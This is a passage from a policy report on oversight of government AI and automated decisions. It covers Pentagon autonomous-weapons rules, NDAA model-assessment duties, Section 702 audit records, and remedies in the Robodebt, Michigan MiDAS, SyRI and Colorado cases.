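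Many people believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. It does not, and the phrase never appears in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which a Washington think tank published before the 2023 update. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that a person must judge the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite that explanation and describe the approval process:

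1. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon.
2. Before the military fields it, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.
3. If there is an "urgent military need", any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

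An auditor could easily check whether each weapon has the signatures required for approval. The requirement for human judgment is harder to check because neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects. An auditor could not say, for example, whether a drone that searches an area for an hour after its operator launches it meets that standard.

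The directive also leaves out some important systems, including autonomous cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that other policies already covered those weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also leaves out software that only recommends targets, which is not an autonomous weapon because a person still orders the strike. If officers defer to such software as readily as the caseworkers in the food stamp experiment deferred to a chatbot, that person may be a weak check on its errors.

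Everyone who approves a weapon or waives the review works for the department, so Congress has added reporting duties. Since the 2024 defence authorisation act, the department has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires it to report each year, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, the department must also tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, though the department can add a classified annex.

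Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department does not have to send a new notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They suggest requiring one, along with regular updates on open-ended waivers. These requirements would be easy to add, and without them an emergency exception could last for years while the committees relied on the original notice.

### The model assessments due by 2028

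The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its own AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, sets this timetable:

| Deadline | What the department must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team led by its chief digital and AI officer |
| 1 January 2027 | Chosen which of its organisations lead on each type of AI application |
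| 1 June 2027 | Finished a standard framework for assessing models |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed every "major" AI system with it |

The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no minimum score for any of these, so the department could meet its duty to assess a model even if the model did badly. Basumallik and colleagues partly defend this choice because a statutory standard might soon be out of date and hard to change. They are more critical of undefined terms such as "governance structures".

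A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or the department's other work, and it is connected to an information system whose failure would be serious. Systems still in research or testing don't count. The 500-user threshold is sensible for office software, but it could exclude the most important weapons and intelligence systems, since a powerful system for planning strikes might have 40 users.

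The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step. If it completes a step late, the briefing is late too, and if it never completes the step, this clause never requires a briefing. Fixed dates for the briefings would have avoided this problem. The team's leader also has a conflict of interest like that of the civilian chief AI officers, because the team's stated purpose includes enabling "rapid development or procurement" of AI models.

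Section 1535 of the same act required the department to set up a steering committee of senior officials by April 2026 to prepare for much more advanced AI. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June 2026, no public information showed whether the department had set it up on time, and the department was not required to disclose this.

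### The June 2026 memorandum

While Congress was asking for assessments, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on 5 June 2026, which covers AI at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also directed agencies to protect those models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta reported.

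The memorandum ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. The updates are to keep pace with AI's abilities and ensure that the systems the department adopts respect the chain of command.

A yearly review is a good idea for a rule that went more than ten years between versions. But respecting the chain of command is a different aim from keeping human judgment over force. A weapon that did exactly what a commander ordered would respect the chain of command even if nobody had thought about the particular target. Congress was entitled only to a briefing, whatever the department changed.

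### The 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so it is one of the few bills through which a limit on military AI could realistically become law. For 2027, both chambers' versions began with provisions on human responsibility for the use of force.

On 8 June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would make it the department's policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Senator Mark Kelly had a separate bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Kelly aimed to keep lethal force under human authority.

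The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted most of the Coons–Reed text and substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The two committees' versions differed mainly in how much they let the department decide.

| | House committee | Senate committee |
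|---|---|---|
| Who sets the details | The department, within a year of enactment | Congress, in the statute |
| Human role | Identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force | Let operators supervise the system, intervene and take manual control |
| Records | Procedures for identifying those people | The data and logic behind target selection |

The Senate committee's version would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the version would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. Basumallik and colleagues add that the committee's version does not directly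 address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use the waiver.

The committee also included a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Other Democratic senators had proposed more specific protections. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed Congress's interest but thought important gaps remained in civilian protection.

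The records of target selection would help an auditor most. An inspector general could pick 50 strikes and use the records to see what the system had recommended and why. The committee gave the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office could not test many weapons against "adaptive adversaries", as the bill requires.

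The House passed its bill on 22 July, a week after Representative Don Beyer introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". Negotiators then worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released their compromise on 8 December.

The first two titles of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on procurement and on research and testing, include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned boats. None of their section headings concerns human responsibility for the use of force, but the negotiators may have kept the Senate's provision, which could be in a later title on policy or acquisition. As of 8 December, both chambers still had to vote on the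 compromise, so the binding rule on human judgment remained the department's own directive.

### Flexibility or statute

The Pentagon argues that it needs flexibility to move quickly. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An enemy could field a new kind of drone before Congress amends an act, and a legal requirement for manual control could be fatal if the enemy jams the radio link. Commanders are also already subject to the law of war, whatever software they use. Before the directive's 2023 update, Horowitz made a more moderate case, calling its approach fundamentally sound.

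Supporters of a statute reply that a rule the department can waive or rewrite does not restrain it. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress argued for firm safeguards in the 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the department's existing legal obligations. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a compromise: Congress would put all or part of the directive into law but keep a power to waive it, perhaps with an expiry date after one or two years.

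The Pentagon's argument is strongest against detailed technical requirements, which may not suit future weapons. It is much weaker against record-keeping and notices to Congress, since neither stops a commander from firing. The nuclear ban would not slow an ordinary battle either. Congress could enact these three rules and leave most design choices to the directive.

### Auditing secret surveillance under Section 702

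Few outsiders have audited secret military AI, but American institutions have checked one secret surveillance programme for years. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The government had more than 290,000 targets in 2024. It also collects the messages that targets send to Americans, and FBI staff can search the collection for a particular American. Each search must be reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence or, in some cases, evidence of a crime.

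Several bodies check these searches. The chief justice selects 11 federal judges for a special court that reviews the programme's rules every year. The court sits in secret and usually hears only from the government, though it can appoint an outside lawyer to argue the other side. The FBI logs its searches for Americans, with a written reason for each. Justice Department lawyers examine samples and must report violations to the court. Congress's intelligence and judiciary committees receive regular reports.

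These checks uncovered serious abuse. In an opinion the government released in 2023, the court described searches on people arrested at the 2020 racial justice protests. In another case, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

In 2021 and 2022, the FBI changed its systems so that searches no longer included Section 702 data by default. Users had to opt in, and a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches. The FBI's internal auditors found that 18% of the searches they sampled from the year before the changes broke the rules, compared with 4% in a sample from after the first changes. Justice Department reviewers put the later rate at about 2%.

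The number of searches for Americans fell even further, according to the intelligence director's annual transparency reports.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The 2021 figure is inflated by about 1.9 million search terms for possible victims of foreign hackers, but the fall is very large even without them. The new default and the lawyers' approval probably contributed more to the improvement than the audits alone, because the court had criticised the FBI's searches since 2018 and the violations had continued. The audits were still essential, because without them the court would not have known how often staff broke the rules.

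Congress wrote many of the changes into law in April 2024. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve each FBI search for an American, and the Justice Department must audit every one. The House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie. The act also set Section 702 to expire in April 2026, so that Congress would have to revisit it. If it expired, surveillance that the court had already certified could continue until the certification ran out.

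The executive branch has since weakened one of the auditors and closed another. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats, published a long unclassified study of Section 702 in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum. A judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer. In May 2025, the FBI closed the internal audit office that had produced the 18% and 4% figures and moved its work to another division.

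### What Section 702 can show about AI

The programme's record is good evidence that auditors can measure compliance in a secret activity and publish the result without revealing sources or methods. It also supports having both insiders and outsiders oversee such an activity. FBI auditors and Justice Department lawyers had clearance and access to the files, and the court could refuse to approve the programme's rules if it objected to their findings.

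This evidence applies less well to a weapon or a model that analyses intelligence. A search is simple to audit because it has a user, a time and a written reason. An auditor who samples an AI system's decisions also has to judge whether the output was right, which may be impossible to establish afterwards for a target in a war zone. The rate of improper searches doesn't measure whether the surveillance was worth having.

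The number of searches can also make auditing difficult. If checking one search takes 15 minutes, a single person could check all 5,518 from 2024 in about nine months. Checking the searches from 2021 would have taken more than 400 people a full year. An AI agent that ran its own searches could easily bring the total back into the millions, and auditors would then have to return to sampling or use AI to do the checking.

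What gets audited also depends on how the rules define a search. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI's widespread improper searching had ended. But the same review described a filter in an FBI system that let staff pull up a particular American's messages with foreign targets without the system logging a search. Until Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in 2024, nobody had counted or audited those uses, because they were not officially searches. An AI model that read the whole collection and picked out Americans of interest could raise the same problem on a much larger scale, unless the rule counted each person it picked out as a search.

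## What follows when a breach is found

When Justice Department lawyers find an improper FBI search, they must report it to a court that can refuse to approve the surveillance programme's rules. Few auditors of government AI can trigger such a serious consequence. An inspector general who finds that an agency never tested a model usually recommends testing it, and the agency usually agrees but keeps using the model in the meantime.

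### From a recommendation to personal liability

The consequences below run roughly from weakest to strongest. Courts and legislatures have dealt with simple formulas for longer than with AI, so several of the examples involve formulas that OMB would not count as AI.

| Consequence | Who can trigger it | Use against government systems |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Inspectors general and audit offices | Common, as in the American reviews of 2026 |
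| Publication | Auditors, regulators, courts and journalists | Common, as with Rotterdam's welfare fraud model |
| Order to stop | Courts and some regulators | Arkansas, 2018: an algorithm that set hours of home care |
| Loss of funds | The legislature | United States, 2003: the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness project |
| Fine on a public body | A regulator, where the law allows it | Netherlands, 2021: €2.75 million against the tax administration |
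| Annulment of decisions | Courts, tribunals or the agency itself | Australia and Michigan |
| Compensation | Courts, or the government in a settlement | Australia and Michigan |
| Personal liability | Prosecutors, disciplinary bodies and injured people | Rare; Australia disciplined officials in 2024 |

The ranking would depend on who is affected. A minister may fear a bad report before an election more than a fine. A claimant whose payments have stopped gains nothing from a fine, which goes to the treasury, but gains a great deal if the decision is annulled.

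M-25-21 also requires agencies to stop non-compliant use, but this depends on the agency admitting that it does not comply, while a court order needs no such admission. In Arkansas, a judge barred the human services department from using an algorithm that had cut many disabled people's hours of home care, because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. The order concerned procedure, so the department could still adopt another formula if it gave proper notice.

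Withdrawing funding is a less precise remedy. Congress ended Total Information Awareness, a project to search personal data for signs of terrorism, by cutting off its funding, but some of the research continued in intelligence agencies.

The EU's AI Act lets each member state decide how far fines apply to its public authorities. Under Article 99, a company that breaks the main rules on high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A ministry could face the same fine, a smaller one or none, depending on the country. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for most other breaches.

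Opponents of such fines argue that they only move public money from one account to another, and that a department may recover the loss by cutting services. Supporters reply that the money comes out of the department's own budget, so its managers have to explain the loss. In 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax administration for unlawfully using nationality data, partly in a system that flagged childcare benefit applications as risky. In June 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 over facial-matching software used to register people for public services cards. It also ordered the department to stop processing the biometric data within nine months unless it could identify a valid legal basis. The department spends more than €20 billion a year, so the order was a far greater threat than the fine.

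### Duties on an agency and rights a person can use

Regulators, auditors and legislatures control most of these sanctions. An affected person can start few of them and often has no rule to rely on. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in North Carolina. Its title uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between formal rules and institutions (*niti*) and what people receive from them (*nyaya*).

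The researchers separate a duty on an agency, which its own superiors enforce, from a right that the affected person can invoke. They propose four questions for any rule or plan:

1. Who is affected?
2. What harm is tracked?
3. Where can a person complain?
4. Who has authority to correct it?

A government can answer the first two with an inventory, but the last two require an office that receives complaints and someone with the power to change the result.

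To apply these questions, the team collected 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina and one from each of the others. A language model suggested labels for the passages, and researchers checked every label they kept. In a test on ten documents, two researchers agreed with the model on 97 of 100 yes-or-no judgements. People alone judged whether each document was legally binding as of 8 September 2026. The team also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July and four after.

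Researchers found that North Carolina had let officials see what AI the state was using before it gave the public any specific way to challenge it. Agencies already had to keep inventories and set up oversight teams, but the protections for people affected by the AI were much weaker.

| What a person needs | What the state had for its own AI | Force |
|---|---|---|
| To learn that AI was used | A duty on agencies to notify people it may affect | Internal duty that creates no enforceable right |
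| To challenge the result | A feedback mechanism, planned for December 2026 | Recommendation |
| To have it corrected | AI liaison officers to escalate problems, planned for December 2027 | Recommendation |

A person refused public assistance in North Carolina can still appeal in the ordinary way, first at a county hearing, then at a state hearing and then in court. But someone who doesn't know that AI was involved has little reason to question its role in the appeal. The team found only one AI-specific remedy in force, against people who make or spread certain sexual images. The roadmap offered only recommendations for harm caused by the state's own systems.

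The explanation is partly legal, because a governor can order agencies to list their systems, but only the legislature can create a right to sue. As one council member put it, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Staff shortages also mattered, because an existing office can compile a list, but a complaints process needs new staff with authority.

Gaikwad and colleagues worry that inventories and roadmaps could make legislators think the problem is solved, a risk they call "legitimacy before protection". They have not shown that this happens. They would test it by seeing whether the state's planned measures turn into offices with real powers in 2026 and 2027, or whether officials cite the roadmap as a reason to wait.

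The distinction between duties and rights is useful well beyond North Carolina, but the evidence is limited. The interviews were with people who helped write the plan, not residents, and one document per state is not enough to show what the other 18 states offer. An agency can also carry out a duty conscientiously even if nobody could sue it for failing to. The study shows which routes are missing on paper, but showing how many people that hurts would require data on real complaints.

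### Colorado's middle course

A law can give people a right that only a public official can enforce, which falls between an internal duty and a right to sue. Colorado chose this arrangement in May 2026, when it replaced an AI law that had never taken effect. The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

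The organisation using the technology must tell people about it beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the technology's part in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The legislature defined that review far more precisely than OMB defined "suitable" oversight. The reviewer must have relevant training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

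Somebody who asks for this review and doesn't get it cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must normally give the organisation 60 days to do so before going to court, but this doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), a cost estimate prepared before the bill passed, the penalty can reach $20,000 per violation. People keep their existing rights, including the right to sue for discrimination, and the new notices may help them discover that they have a case.

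It is less clear whether the act covers the state's own agencies. The legislature listed "essential government services and public benefits" among the covered fields, which would be odd if no public body had to comply. It also wrote special provisions for organisations, many of them public schools, that are subject to the federal law on student records. Colorado Legislative Council Staff assumed that state agencies would have to comply and that the governor's technology office would help them.

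However, the duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", and the act does not specify whether this includes a government department. A state agency could argue that governing is not doing business. The attorney general's explanation of the draft rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), does not settle the point either. A private contractor that decides benefit claims for the state would fit the definition more easily. The better reading includes agencies, because the reference to public benefits would otherwise lose much of its purpose, but a court might disagree.

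Even then, the act might not cover a model like DWP's. It excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from the decisions it covers. The same clause mentions controls "required under state or federal law", so lawyers could argue about whether it exempts all fraud detection or only what the law requires. If it exempts all fraud detection, a state could wrongly accuse thousands of benefit claimants of fraud without breaking this act.

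Enforcement will also depend heavily on one office, the attorney general's department. The legislature gave it $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for one year, mainly to write the rules. After that, the department must investigate complaints within its existing budget. It also represents state agencies in court, so enforcing the act against one of them could mean suing its own client.

The department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt, as quoted in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber objected that this statement is not binding and asked for a formal grace period of at least 12 months. It has a point about certainty, which matters as much to the public as to business. Attorney General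 Phil Weiser's term ends in January 2027, just as the duties begin, and his successor could be stricter or more lenient.

A federal court also intervened in April 2026, ordering the attorney general not to enforce the old law, or any law amending it, until the rules were complete and the court had ruled in a lawsuit brought by the AI company xAI. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the rules. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC* on 20 November 2026 that the law was still due to take effect on 1 January.

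From January 2028, the attorney general must report to the legislature each year on the number of cases brought and 60-day warnings given. These reports would show whether anyone enforces the law, and against whom. But the subsection that contains both the reporting duty and the warning period expires on 1 January 2030, so the legislature will receive only two reports unless it extends the subsection.

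### An ombudsman and a claimant without documents

Someone with a right to complain still needs evidence. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, published in August 2026, explores how a complaint might fail without it. The researchers studied Avola, a tool that applies written welfare rules to help caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible. They worked with eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups. Participants mapped who controls the system and who receives information about it, and the researchers used the maps to work out how safeguards could fail.

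In one scenario, a claimant who was wrongly refused benefits complains to the municipality. The complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the file, and nobody combines it with similar complaints to look for a common fault. The claimant then goes to the ombudsman, who asks how the software applies the law. The municipality provides its fundamental rights assessment, which mentions pre-launch "legal tests" but does not describe them. The ombudsman therefore cannot tell the claimant whether the software applied the law incorrectly.

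Another scenario ends in civil court, where a claimant would have trouble proving a pattern of mistakes. The public register shows only that the municipality completed its privacy and fundamental rights assessments. A claimant who obtained the full rights assessment through a freedom of information request would find no error rates in it. When asked about error rates, the municipality had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

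These cases are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. Eight participants from one city are too few to show how common the problem is. But the documents do have gaps. The municipality cooperated and still could not supply figures it had never collected. A stronger right to see its files would not have helped, so the duty to measure errors has to apply before anyone complains.

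### SyRI: a court strikes down the legal basis

Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, was a Dutch government system that combined data from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Its legal basis dated from 2014. The risk model was secret, but the legislation was public, so the problem could be found without a whistleblower or an audit. Seven claimants, including human rights and privacy organisations, sued the state in 2018.

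On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled against the government, finding that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the court accepted that fighting fraud was a "pressing social need" but found no fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's privacy.

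The state's secrecy counted against it. Under Article 8, a government has to justify its interference with private life, and the court could not check the state's claims about a model the state would not disclose. In Avola's hypothetical, the burden instead falls on the claimant, because a person who alleges an error normally has to prove it. The outcome can therefore depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on how much either side knows.

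*Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* (ESCR-Net, 2020) describes the remedy as an order to stop using SyRI, while the Dutch law report (Dommering, 2020, *NJ 2020/386*) describes it as a declaration that the provisions were not binding. The practical result was the same, because the government did not appeal and gave up the system. The judgment came about two years after the lawsuit began and six years after the law.

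The claimants had challenged the legislation itself, so the court did not need to establish how many people SyRI had flagged, and nobody received compensation through the case. The ruling also could not stop parliament from passing a new law, and in 2024 it passed one on data sharing between public bodies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

### Robodebt: an unlawful formula and 433,000 people

Australia's Robodebt shows how long a government can continue a scheme after its own lawyers have warned it. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government compared benefit recipients' yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. When the two didn't match and the person could not provide payslips, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the year and used that average to calculate a debt.

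Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed on benefits. Averaging that income over the year would show them earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. They would seem to have hidden income and would receive a bill for benefits they had been entitled to.

Social security law based entitlement on the income people had in each fortnight, so an average could not by itself prove a debt. Government lawyers had said in 2014 that the proposed method did not fit the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal. The tribunal's decisions at Carney's level were private, so other people with identical debts did not learn of his ruling.

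A public ruling came only in November 2019, nearly five years after the internal legal warning. Madeleine Masterton had sued that February, but the government cancelled her debt, leaving little for a court to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained the November ruling, a Federal Court declaration that the demand for money was invalid. By then, the government consented to it.

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It cancelled the debts and refunded the money. In 2021 a court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation, or about A$260 for each affected person if divided equally before legal costs. A royal commission then used its power to compel testimony from ministers and officials, and uncovered much more about what officials had known. This greatly increased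 the value of the lawsuit, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

Individuals faced milder consequences. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. The sanctions included reprimands, fines and demotions. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

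Robodebt was arithmetic, not machine learning, so the same formula in an American agency could have escaped OMB's minimum practices.

### Michigan: accusations without a hearing

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its automated system, MiDAS, in October 2013. When records from employers and claimants disagreed, the system could send the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official examining the case. Like the Australian scheme, it sometimes spread income evenly over a longer period, which created false discrepancies.

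The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment and interest. A person wrongly accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, and the state seized tax refunds and wages to collect the money. The state falsely accused about 40,000 people. The agency reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed 20,965 (93%).

The rule at stake was due process, the constitutional requirement that the state give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking their property. The breach came to light because people who had lost money found lawyers, who saw the same pattern in case after case. A lawsuit followed in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year.

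The state refunded about $21 million in 2017, but the claim for damages took longer. Michigan argued that the claimants had sued too late, and the state's supreme court did not resolve that argument until 2019. In 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for this violation of its constitution. The state then settled for $20 million, nine years after the system went live. If one justice had voted differently, claimants might have received only their refunds, without compensation for lost homes or ruined credit.

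Some claimants also sued officials personally. American officials usually have "qualified immunity", which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused several Michigan officials this protection at an early stage, because the right to notice and a hearing was clearly established. The claim could proceed, but the court did not find anyone liable. An official who broke a newer rule, such as a duty to test a model for bias, would have a much better chance of immunity.

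### Private lawsuits or public enforcement

In all three cases, private claimants achieved results that regulators and auditors had not. They could sue without a minister's permission, and the courts could rule against a government that wanted to keep its system. These cases are a biased sample, though, because failed lawsuits and unnoticed breaches seldom become famous.

They also involved harm that was easy to see. People in Australia and Michigan received demands for money, and the legislation behind SyRI was public. Someone whose request for a DWP advance is delayed by a day would probably never learn that a model had selected it, and could hardly afford to sue over the delay. But a model that unfairly selected one group across a million requests could do considerable damage without giving any individual a case worth bringing.

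A public enforcer suits that kind of breach better. It can demand data on everyone, look for patterns and act before a particular victim comes forward. But it can be slow too. The Irish regulator opened its inquiry into facial matching in 2021 and took four years to decide it. A public enforcer is also exposed to politics through its budget, appointments and choice of cases, as the dismissal of the inspectors general showed. Colorado's attorney general is elected separately from the governor, which gives the office some independence, but voters are unlikely to choose a candidate based on their record on automated decisions.

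Colorado's decision to rely on the attorney general alone is therefore hard to justify for public benefits. One argument for it is that organisations could face too many private suits over trivial mistakes in their notices. A legislature could address this by letting only the public enforcer act on notice violations and letting individuals sue only when an agency refuses the human review it owes them. It could also let civil society groups sue on behalf of people who don't know they have been affected, as the SyRI claimants in effect did.

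The choice of remedy can reduce the need for either kind of enforcement. Under the six-part rule for the advances model, if DWP refuses a request without a complete log entry, it must decide the request again. The missing entry would be enough, so the claimant would not have to prove that the model was biased or the reviewer careless. DWP would repeat some work and approve a few requests it should have refused, but it could avoid most of this by keeping the log. The claimant would still have to find out that the entry was missing, so DWP should have to include a copy of the log entry with every refusal.
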